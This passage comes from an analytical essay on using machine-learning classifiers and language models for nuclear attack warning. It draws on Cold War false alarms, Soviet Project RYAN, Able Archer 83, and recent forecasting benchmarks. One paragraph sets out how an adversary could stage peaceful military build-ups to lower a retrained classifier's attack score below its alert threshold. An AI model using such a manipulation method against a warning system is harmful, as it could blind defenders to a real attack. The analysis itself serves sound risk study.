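Littlewood and Strigini warn that correcting a program can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can show that it has not. Retraining a classifier raises the same problem because it changes the weights. A model replaced every six months never builds up more than about 180 days of its own live record, which by the rule of three can show at best that f is below about 1.7 per cent. Developers can test the new model on older data, but those data may be out of date or already part of its training.

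A medical case shows how little a record without false positives can establish. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes the case of Casey, a baby whose father co-wrote the paper. She tested positive for a disorder that affects about one in 250,000 newborns, in a screening programme that had tested 13,000 babies without a positive result. If the test's false-positive rate was zero, as that record suggested, Casey certainly had the disorder. If the rate was at the upper limit given by the rule of three, the probability that she had it was only 1.7 per cent.

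To get a single answer, Smith and colleagues used information from the test's developers, which they treated as equivalent to one false positive in 1,000 earlier tests. Adding the 13,000 clean results gave an expected false-positive rate of one in 14,000 and a 5.3 per cent chance that Casey was ill. Other reasonable starting assumptions gave expected rates of one in 2,300 or one in 30,000. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy.

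*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that deliberately conservative estimates, such as always using the upper limit, can lead to worse decisions later. In crisis warning, an exaggerated false-alarm rate makes real alarms look less credible, which could lead to a missed attack.

### Detection and calibration without any attacks

The detection rate is the number of attack days with an alarm divided by the number of attack days. If the record contains no attacks, this is zero divided by zero, and every value of s from 0 to 100 per cent fits equally well. The 99 per cent in the examples above is therefore an assumption that no peacetime test could support. Tactical sensors are easier to check. According to Marsh's *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), NORAD evaluates its system on foreign missile tests, which can show whether its sensors pick up launches.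 Nobody stages equally realistic test preparations for a nuclear war.

When the detection rate is unknown, the absence of an alarm is the hardest result to interpret. In the invented crisis, with a base rate of one in a thousand, a day without an alarm has about a one in 100,000 chance of being an attack day if s is 99 per cent. If s is 50 per cent, the chance is one in 2,000. If the classifier cannot detect this kind of attack at all, the absence of an alarm provides no reassurance.

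Calibration is similarly hard to test on a record without attacks. A few harmless days with scores of 88 per cent could show that a model overestimates the risk of attack. But the record cannot show whether low scores are too low, because even a constant score of zero would fit it.

Even the base rate is mostly a guess. The world has gone about 30,000 days since 1945 without a nuclear attack, so the rule of three rules out only rates above roughly one in 10,000 days. At that upper limit, 9 per cent of the alarms in the peacetime example would be real, rather than 0.1 per cent. Barrett and colleagues applied the same kind of bound to 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, meaning one that starts because one side mistakenly believes the other has attacked. They could reject only annual probabilities above about 8 per cent, and acknowledged that many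 readers would find that limit too high to be a useful check.

### What American missile warning recorded

The best public false-alarm statistics come from American missile warning in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They show how often officers held conferences to assess a signal. They concern tactical warning, where officers judged the output of older, rule-based software, so they are not the error rates of a machine-learning model.

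In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compared what they saw. If the signal might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but none had ever taken place, according to Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators. Marsh, then a Navy lieutenant, obtained these counts from NORAD:

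| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The false-alarm rate depends on which conferences count as alarms. The 999 display conferences on possible threats averaged one every two and a half days, while the six threat assessment conferences averaged less than one a year. No missile attack conference is known to have taken place. By the rule of three, seven years without one implies a daily rate below about 0.12 per cent, a limit slightly above the 0.1 per cent assumed in the invented example.

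Conferences on possible threats increased nearly sixfold in seven years. Sennott and Crissey, two earlier analysts, had counted them as false alarms and concluded that the danger of accidental war was growing. Marsh objected that NORAD had added more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference. All three changes would increase the count even if the warning system worked as well as before. Marsh's explanation is plausible, but the published totals do not show how much each change contributed.

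Barrett and colleagues used these counts to estimate the annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations of events would lead to the outcome. They ran it 10,000 times, each time drawing the yearly number of display conferences from the seven totals for 1977–1983. They also drew values for how often crises occur, how long officers take to resolve an alarm, and whether leaders would launch. The probability that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is:

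e^(−w/y)

Here w is the time available for a decision and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of y. If the United States were prepared to launch on evidence from one type of sensor, its leaders would most likely have about 20 minutes to respond to an apparent attack by land-based missiles, and just over three minutes for submarine-launched ones. By the formula, 0.3 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved when time ran out for land-based missiles, and about 40 per cent for submarine-launched ones.

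The model's average estimate of the annual chance of inadvertent war was 2 per cent. The median was 0.9 per cent, and the 90 per cent range ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent. About half the estimated risk came from crises, although the model's central values imply a crisis on only about one day in 850. The team had no past cases from which to estimate the chance that leaders would launch on a mistaken warning during a crisis, so it gave every value from 0 to 100 per cent equal weight.

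Barrett and colleagues allowed for leaders accepting weaker evidence in a crisis, but assumed that false signals arrive at a constant rate. A crisis could cause a classifier to produce more of them, and their model would then underestimate the risk from false signals. The false-alarm counts are also old, because as of 2013 NORAD had released no rates since the mid-1980s.

Two of the three researchers later worked on the broader model from Baum and colleagues, which covers 14 routes to nuclear war. That paper gives no overall probability because an estimate would require "considerable guesswork". The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) suggests that decision-makers may get more use from narrower questions, such as how often a particular radiation detector gives false positives and false negatives. A developer could measure these error rates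 for a classifier that recognises launchers in photographs, but not for one that judges why the launchers moved.

### Choosing a threshold

Hart and Goldwater call it "a continuing problem" to make sensors sensitive enough to catch every launch without flooding the system with irrelevant signals. Suppose that lowering a classifier's threshold raises its detection rate from 90 to 99 per cent and its false-alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. In the invented crisis, the share of alarms that are real would then fall from 90 to 50 per cent.

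Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each error costs. If p is the probability of attack, staying silent has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. An alarm is the better choice when:

p > F / (F + M)

For a government that would ride out an attack and retaliate with surviving forces, a false alarm may mean little more than bomber crews running to their aircraft. If missing an attack is 100 times as bad as that, an alarm is worthwhile whenever the probability of attack is above about 1 per cent.

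A false alarm and a missed attack both do more harm if the government plans to launch before enemy warheads land. A false alarm might now start a nuclear war. If the chance of that is one in ten and the war would do 1,000 units of harm, a false alarm does about 100 units of harm on average. A missed attack might do 200, because the government would lose missiles in their silos that it had meant to fire. The threshold for acting rises to 33 per cent. At the peacetime false-alarm rate, an alarm in the invented crisis has a 50 per cent chance of being real, which is above the threshold. At the crisis false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the chance is only 2 per cent, so a government relying on its peacetime tests would act when it should not.

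The United States kept the option of launching promptly in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a War on the Rocks article by Nuño and Standley. Marsh estimated that launching on a single type of sensor would expose a president to about one false alarm a year. Waiting for a second type to agree would lengthen the interval to more than 19,000 years, if the two produced false alarms independently. But Nuño and Standley point out that requiring agreement also makes the system more likely to miss a real attack, and that an enemy could deliberately cause false alarms so that operators hesitate when a real attack comes.

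A crisis classifier could also affect how officers interpret sensor alarms. According to the nuclear-command scholar Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave strategic intelligence the same weight as infrared satellites or radar during the Cold War. Any two of the three could justify high confidence that an attack was under way, so high tension and one false sensor alarm might have been enough to justify it. Under Bayes' rule, strategic warning raises the base rate officers apply to the next sensor alarm. If a classifier's mistaken warning led them to raise that rate from one in a million to one in a thousand, an alarm with the error rates in the first example would appear to have a 50 per cent chance of being real, instead of 0.1 per cent.

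## Past warning failures in situations the system was not built for

Warning systems have mistaken the moon, sunlight, a research rocket and a friendly aircraft for an attack, and experienced analysts have mistaken preparations for war for another exercise. The Cold War systems didn't learn from data as today's models do, but followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. The radars and software in the 1995 and 2003 cases below also followed preset rules. Where people matched new events to known patterns themselves, they relied on memory, doctrine or lists of indicators. These cases are no basis for estimating how often a trained classifier would err, but participants and investigators recorded how people and systems fitted each new situation into an old category, and what corrected the mistake.

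| Case | Observation | Pattern it matched | Who made the match | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Radar echoes from the rising moon | Missiles coming over the horizon | Software | Officers who asked where the Soviet leader was |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Sunlight on high clouds | Heat of rocket motors | Software | The duty officer, then radars that detected nothing |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A large research rocket | A missile from a submarine | Radar and people | Tracking, which showed it flying away from Russia |
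| Patriot battery, 2003 | A British aircraft returning to base | A missile that homes on radars | Software, and a crew that accepted its label | Nothing, until after the aircraft was lost |
| Project RYAN, 1983 | A NATO nuclear exercise | A surprise attack disguised as an exercise | Mostly people | Probably the uneventful end of the exercise |
| Egypt, 1973 | Troops massing at the Suez Canal | Earlier exercises | People | An agent's warning, hours before the attack |
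| Russia, 2021–22 | Troops massing around Ukraine | The build-up of spring 2021 | People, in some governments | Intelligence on Russian plans, or the invasion itself |

### Objects mistaken for missiles

On 5 October 1960, the computer at the American early-warning radar in Thule, Greenland, signalled a mass missile attack, by the usual account with 99.9 per cent certainty. The radar had been working for less than a week. It had picked up an echo from the moon, which was rising over Norway, and the system's designers had made no provision for an object 384,000 kilometres away. A radar works out distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. The moon's echo took about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar had sent many more pulses. The computer paired the echo with a recent pulse, which placed the object a few thousand kilometres away, where a missile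 might be.

Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander of NORAD, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made an attack on the United States seem unlikely. The computer had no rule that took his location into account. Engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from the moon, but this fix did not cover other unexpected signals.

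The false alarm Stanislav Petrov handled on 26 September 1983 also had a natural cause. Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. That night the sun, a satellite and high clouds lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor, and the software classed the bright spots as rocket motors. Petrov suspected an error, as The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* recounts, and ground radars later showed no missiles.

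Geist and Lohn cite this malfunction as a reason to think AI could make nuclear war less likely by making early warning more reliable. A model trained on years of satellite images might well learn to recognise such reflections. But the Soviet system had been in service only since 1982, so a learned model in its place would have had few or no images of that alignment to learn from.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket to study the northern lights. It was larger than the research rockets usually launched from that site, and to Russian radar operators it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Russian planners had long worried about a single warhead exploding high overhead to blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, which would have prevented the mistake if the message had reached the radar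 crews. In the invented launcher example, a prior announcement likewise lowers the score only if somebody enters it.

The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was reportedly switched on for the first time in an emergency. Within minutes, tracking showed the rocket was heading away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that Russian leaders ever took the threat seriously and suspect the briefcase story was partly for show.

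On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, failures by both software and people led an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait to shoot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The battery's software classified objects by how they flew, and the Tornado's descent towards the battery met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The criteria covered missiles of this type from around the world, whether or not Iraq was likely to have them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so it did not identify itself as friendly. The battery's crew had no full link to the wider air-defence network and about a minute to decide whether to fire.

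British investigators blamed the classification criteria, the crew's training, the rules for firing and the battery's isolation. Automation bias may have played a part, though the crew also had other reasons to fire because they believed a missile was coming at them. Iraq's air force did not fly during the war, while the coalition flew tens of thousands of sorties. Almost anything in the sky that looked like an aircraft was therefore friendly, but a rule based only on flight path did not include that information.

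The best-known American false alarm was a different kind of error. On 9 November 1979, data from a training tape entered the live warning system, and screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. The software classified the data correctly, because the tape was meant to look like an attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no launches. The remedy was to keep test data away from live displays rather than to improve the software's categories.

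### Project RYAN's computer and its indicators

These systems all classified objects already in the air. The Soviet programme RYAN had the harder task of judging, before any launch, whether the United States was preparing to attack. The name is a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", and some accounts add a V, for the Russian word for "surprise". RYAN combined a computer model with a worldwide search for indicators, which makes it the nearest Cold War equivalent of a strategic crisis classifier.

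*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret American review released in 2015, gives the fullest public description of the computer. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House, drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. The review reported that the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed the computer model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The model held 40,000 weighted military, economic and political elements. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and currency reserves.

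The output was Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 percent, though they would have preferred 70, and dangerously inferior at 40. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45.

The model resembled the weighted sum in a logistic regression, but specialists apparently chose the weights themselves. According to the Board, the elements reportedly came from the factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. The model measured strength, not intentions, and KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. On that assumption, a few bad years for the Soviet economy would look like a growing danger of attack, even if nothing had changed in Washington. There was evidence against that assumption, since the United States had held a much larger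 nuclear lead in the 1950s and had not attacked.

How much the model influenced Soviet leaders is uncertain. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, describes a computer-based KGB estimate from early 1981 that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. Fischer considers this a long-range forecast that the leadership treated as an immediate danger. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The Board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans, though it suspected that a numerical answer appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers. But the East German spy chief Markus Wolf remarked, in files examined in *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer), that Soviet computer projects were in danger of never being put into practice.

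Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, after Stalin had dismissed repeated warnings. Fischer argues that memories of that attack influenced both RYAN and the Soviet leadership's view of the threat. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, publicly compared the United States with Nazi Germany and wrote that surprise mattered even more than it had in the Second World War. The former KGB general Oleg Kalugin, in an account quoted by the Nuclear Museum, recalled RYAN's slogan as "do not miss the moment when the West is about to launch war".

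This amounts to setting a very low threshold. A government that had once missed a catastrophic attack was willing to accept many false alarms to avoid missing another. The precedent showed how much damage a missed attack could do, but it was a poor guide to how likely an attack was, because an American president, unlike Hitler, faced an enemy with thousands of nuclear weapons.

KGB stations abroad received their first RYAN instructions in November 1981. A telegram to London in February 1983 listed seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out how much blood was in blood banks and watch both the places where nuclear decisions were made and the heads of churches and banks. In the United States they were also to monitor the movement of money, gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings, apparently on the theory that well-informed people would protect their valuables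 before a war.

By October 1983 the KGB had filled seven binders with possible indicators. These grew into a catalogue of 292, covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. One version, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack*, is dated 26 November 1984. In 1986 East German intelligence estimated that it could cover 226 of the 292, at least partly.

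The longer a list of indicators is, the more of them will appear by chance. If each of those 226 indicators had a 1 per cent chance of appearing on an ordinary day, independently of the others, an average of about two would appear each day, and only about one day in ten would have none. Analysts would need to know how often each indicator appeared in normal times, and the KGB had no such record for most of them. Jones nevertheless finds that the full catalogue makes RYAN look more rational than earlier accounts had suggested. For instance, its watchers had identified the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war.

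The reporting rules made the evidence worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described a "vicious circle" in which officers had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it, and Moscow then grew more worried and asked for more. From February 1983 it wanted a report every two weeks, whether or not there was anything new. The Board found that none of the London officers who worked on RYAN's political reporting believed an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and thought the station had encouraged the mistake by sending alarmist reports to satisfy demand. Reports prompted by the KGB's own worry came back to it as evidence, as in the invented example of extra satellite coverage, although here no computer was involved.

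### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence routinely monitored it, but the November 1983 version was different. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started on general alert, but this time they moved up to it from normal readiness. NATO also tried out new procedures for nuclear release messages, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, add that the larger exercise that included Able Archer had flown 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

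Several of these events matched indicators in the later RYAN catalogue, including large troop movements by air and changes in military communications. They also fitted a scenario Soviet officers had often rehearsed. In Warsaw Pact exercises, NATO always began its surprise attack from a large training manoeuvre, before it was fully ready. Soviet plans for a pre-emptive attack on NATO started the same way. Part of the pattern Soviet officers were looking for may therefore have come from their own plans.

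On 8 or 9 November, KGB headquarters sent its stations in western Europe a cable wrongly reporting that American bases had gone on alert. According to Gordievsky, whose account Fischer summarises, the cable offered several explanations. The alert might be a response to the recent bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, part of army manoeuvres, or the start of a countdown to a nuclear attack. Headquarters asked the stations to check. The KGB had the facts wrong, but it kept several interpretations open, which a classifier with two categories cannot do.

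Soviet forces had already reacted by flying more than 36 intelligence missions, carrying nuclear weapons to delivery units by helicopter, and suspending other flights, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned on 5 November that Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany were on heightened alert. In a 1989 memorandum, printed in an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's official history of the period, he estimated that at least 108 armed aircraft were ready to take off within 30 minutes if the alert order applied to all of these units. At the time, he advised his commander to keep watching but not to raise the American alert, because the evidence was insufficient. He wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised had he known what he later found out.

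American warning officers also made a false match. The Soviet alert began on a Wednesday night. No aircraft flew on Thursday or Friday, the weekend followed, and Monday was a Soviet holiday. Each day without flights had an ordinary explanation, so the officers did not notice the suspension for about a week, until photographs showed fully armed fighters. The classifier in the hypothetical submarine attack made a similar mistake when it took the absence of familiar signs for a quiet day.

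### How close the danger was

Historians still disagree about what the alert meant. The Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought that some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. But it found it hard to judge how worried they were, because American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. Jones and colleagues consider the review the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real, because the Board had access to all the American intelligence files.

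Fischer was more sceptical, although he accepted that Soviet leaders' broader fear of war was real. An American expert had asked several senior Soviet political and military officials about Able Archer, and none had heard of it. Fischer concluded that the exercise seemed to have made a bigger impression in the White House than in the Kremlin. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, goes further, arguing that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time and that the Warsaw Pact observed the exercise calmly. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, thinks RYAN probably did not play a central part in the crisis.

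The East German files that Schaefer and colleagues present give the sceptics some support. East Germany, the KGB's main source of foreign intelligence, began systematic RYAN work only in early 1985, and no RYAN report from November 1983 has yet been found. Gordievsky, the chief witness on RYAN, did not know about the air force alert. The programme and the alert are well documented, but the link between them is an inference, and there is no evidence that the computer played any part that November. The *Editorial Note* concludes that the reason for the Soviet reaction remains unclear.

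The Board criticized American analysts more harshly than Soviet ones. In two 1984 intelligence estimates, American analysts had confidently stated that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, and had dismissed the war talk as propaganda. The Board objected that these analysts knew little about how Soviet leaders thought and had explained away facts that did not fit. It quoted an internal study of earlier intelligence failures, completed in December 1983, which found that each failure had involved a break with the past, and that precedent had been of little use to analysts in such cases and had sometimes misled them.

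RYAN's monthly reports continued until April 1989, after the fears that led to the program had faded and the superpowers had begun dismantling missiles together. But the people writing the reports had become more discerning, and in their report on Able Archer 87 they described NATO's move to a war footing as simulated.

### Attacks mistaken for exercises

Israel suffered the kind of attack the Soviet leadership feared, one disguised as an exercise. Egypt called up and released reservists about twenty times in 1973 before it attacked on 6 October. Israel had partly mobilised in response to one build-up that spring, at considerable expense, but no war came. In early October Egyptian troops gathered at the Suez Canal again, and Egypt announced another exercise. Israeli military intelligence judged war unlikely. It also held a theory, known as "the Concept", that Egypt would not attack until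 it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel.

People, with no machine classifier involved, matched Egypt's activity to its earlier exercises, and not all of them agreed. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, wrote on 1 and 3 October that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the reports on. Soviet advisers' families began leaving Egypt, which had not happened during the earlier exercises. Late on 5 October an Egyptian agent, Ashraf Marwan, warned that war would start the next day. Israel began to mobilise on the morning of 6 October, and Egypt and Syria attacked at about two that afternoon.

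Twenty harmless call-ups are weaker evidence than they seem. By the rule of three, the chance that the next one is real could still be as high as about 15 per cent. Even that limit assumes that the chance stays the same from one call-up to the next, and that chance changes once a government has decided on war.

Russia's build-up in the spring of 2021 set a similar precedent. About 100,000 troops gathered near Ukraine's borders and in Crimea. On 22 April the Russian defence minister announced that the exercises were over and the troops would go home, though much of their equipment stayed. When forces massed again that autumn, governments disagreed about what much the same satellite images meant. The United States and Britain warned of an invasion, while many officials in Kyiv and continental Europe expected more pressure, or at most a limited attack. France's most senior military officer,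 Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. Russia described its deployment in Belarus in February 2022 as an exercise, and invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

Some governments anticipated Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and others did not. By most accounts, the Americans and British had intelligence on Russia's plans, which troop counts could not reveal. American officials also told reporters in January that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the border, an indicator similar to one used in RYAN. It may have been more useful in 2022 than it was for RYAN because analysts could compare it with Russia's buildup the previous spring.

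An adversary can set the false precedents that Geist and Lohn warned about in 2018 by choosing how it behaves. It needs no access to the AI system, and every record in the data would be genuine. Suppose a classifier has learned from ten military build-ups, four of which ended in an attack, so it scores a new build-up at 0.4. If the adversary then stages fifteen more that end peacefully, retraining lowers the score to 4 in 25, or 0.16. If the threshold for an alert is 0.3, the next build-up won't trigger one.

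A state can create a false precedent without intending to. Egyptian leaders later described their deception as planned, but some of the earlier call-ups may have been preparations for a war they then postponed. Moscow may have massed troops in early 2021 to pressure Kyiv and Washington, to rehearse, or to lull its opponents. A developer would label these cases "no attack" whatever the motive, so the effect on the model's weights would be the same.

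### A model that learned from past attacks

Raven Sentry is the only system among these cases that learned from data. American intelligence officers in Afghanistan began developing it in 2019, with help from outside engineers, to warn of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. It used unclassified material, including records of earlier attacks, weather, news reports, social media and commercial satellite images. Some patterns dated from the Soviet occupation in the 1980s, when other insurgents had attacked the same places. Attacks were also more likely in dry weather, at temperatures above 4°C and with little moonlight.

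Thomas Spahr, a US Army colonel who had served on the intelligence staff in Kabul, described the results in the army journal *Parameters* in 2024. By October 2020 the model was about 70 per cent accurate, meaning that an attack followed in 70 per cent of the cases it rated 80 to 90 per cent likely, its highest range. Spahr considered the model comparable to human analysts, but much faster.

The 70 per cent figure is impressive for a war zone, but it means the model was overconfident by 10 to 20 percentage points. It covers only the model's warnings and leaves out attacks the model had rated unlikely, so it is not a detection rate.

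Raven Sentry also had advantages that a nuclear classifier would lack. The Taliban attacked so often that the developers had many labelled cases and could find out within days whether a warning had been right. The weather and the moon affected the attackers' choices whether or not they knew about the model. Spahr expected future adversaries to learn to deceive such systems.

The model had little exposure to a change of that kind, because the Americans shut it down when they left Afghanistan in August 2021. The accuracy figure dates from ten months earlier. Over those months, the Taliban moved from raids to a nationwide offensive and took many district centres through negotiated surrenders, where there was no attack to predict.

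## Whether general-purpose language models escape the limits of historical data

Raven Sentry's developers could train it on past attacks, but a developer working on nuclear crises has none to use. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, seems to offer a way around this problem. Its developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, then to follow instructions and work through problems. An analyst can describe a situation in ordinary sentences and ask how likely an attack is, without anyone first assembling a labelled set of past crises.

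### The case for language models

The toy classifier put the probability of attack preparation at 88 per cent in the solar storm case because it had no input for storms. An analyst could tell a language model about the storm and the epidemic in one sentence, or the model could find both in the news. Its training text probably covers how solar storms disrupt radio. It may also cover May 1967, when a storm jammed American early-warning radars and officers at first suspected the Soviet Union. The model can combine these facts even if they never occurred together in a past crisis.

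A language model's training text also includes doctrine. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and books that explain why are part of that text. There is some evidence that models draw on such material. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise governments in invented crises. In a sample of answers that they read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

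New information is also easy to give to a language model. If Russia put nuclear weapons into orbit, a user could describe the event to the model in a paragraph, whereas a conventional classifier would need a new variable and past cases in which that variable mattered. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) counts the ability to revise a prediction quickly when news arrives as one of two structural advantages that language models may have over human forecasters. The other is the ability to take in far more varied text than any person could.

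### The case against

The text used to train language models was written in the past and is mostly about the past. A few crises dominate it. Many books cover Cuba in 1962, while the Soviet-Chinese clashes of 1969 are much less familiar to English-language readers, and crises that stayed secret are absent. A model trained on thousands of accounts of Cuba may too readily compare whatever an analyst describes to Cuba, much as leaders compared crises to Munich.

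The many nuclear wars since 1945 that appear in a language model's training text are all imagined, in novels, films, war games and planning studies. A model can therefore learn how such a war begins only from people's guesses. These probably lean towards escalation, because a crisis that ends quietly makes a less interesting novel and leaves historians less to study. Nobody can list a language model's assumptions, because they are spread over billions of sentences, whereas the designers of a crisis simulator have to write theirs down.

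The lack of feedback is harder to overcome. Developers can improve a model's forecasts by training it on questions that have already been settled and rewarding accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, which covers training of this general kind, notes that good worked examples of forecasting are scarce because people find forecasting hard too. Settled questions about nuclear attack don't help either, because the answers are all "no", and training on them would push a language model's estimates towards zero, as it does with a classifier's scores. Practice on elections and interest rates might build general skill that carries over, but this has not been tested in a nuclear crisis.

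### Why past crises make bad tests

An obvious test would be to give a model the intelligence Israel had on 4 October 1973 and ask whether Egypt was about to attack. It would very likely answer yes, but its training text includes the history of the Yom Kippur War, so the right answer could come from memory rather than judgement. Deleting the names might not help much, because a canal, twenty call-ups of reservists and the hurried departure of foreign advisers' families are enough to identify the case.

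This problem, usually called test contamination, is a form of the data leakage that spoiled the civil-war studies. Kapoor and Narayanan could correct the errors in those studies and run the models again, but a government that buys a commercial language model can't remove one war from the model's training text. It may not even know what that text contained, because developers often keep it secret.

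*LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, shows the effect in a field with plenty of data. It had language models predict which way share prices would move in two periods, one after their training ended and one, January 2023 to June 2024, that their training text already covered. Accuracy was often higher for the earlier period, and *LEAF* attributes this to contamination. A developer who tested only on that period would often have overestimated the models' ability to forecast.

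There are two ways to test a model on events that weren't in its training data. One is to ask about events that have not happened yet, as ForecastBench, a running competition between AI systems and people, does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers ForecastBench free of contamination for that reason. The other is to invent a world and simulate what happens in it. Both have a drawback for nuclear warning. Waiting for real outcomes produces many examples of crises without an attack, and the correct answer in an invented crisis is whatever its designer decided.

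### The forecasting record in 2026

In 2026, AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the future, or came so close that the difference is hard to measure.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 points, roughly what a forecaster gains by giving a probability of 73 instead of 70 per cent to an event that then happens. It projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

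In July, earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several language models and a pipeline that breaks a question into parts and searches for recent information. It was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute considers these questions the better test of judgement because more of them concern one-off events. The benchmark's other questions are generated from data series such as share prices or ACLED's conflict counts, where a forecaster can do fairly well by looking up base rates.

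The comparison is weak on the human side because the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The institute has to extrapolate from their results that year, adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes this, among other things. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are sound. The 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as they go. Some of the "market" questions were about football goals or monthly temperatures, unlike the novel, data-poor problems that officials bring to the company. AI systems may also be relying on the crowd's forecasts. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices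 in its prompt.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse on market questions than they would have by repeating the price they were given, and that none reliably did better. The superforecaster median didn't either, so the result is little evidence that people forecast better than machines. It matters for crisis warning because a market price pools the judgement of many people who follow a subject, and there may be no price for a question such as why a rival's launchers left their garrison last night.

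Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest with a fresh human benchmark. Ten of its professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, known as bots, answer the same questions, and neither team's forecasts are visible to the other. For a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the bots' score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score favours the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, which on yes-or-no questions means they gave about 18 per cent less probability to what actually happened than the professionals did. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was −1.25 by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives a summer figure of −0.26, far too small to distinguish from luck. Good Judgment had pointed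 to Metaculus as a place where professionals still won "by a large margin", but that is no longer true. However, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

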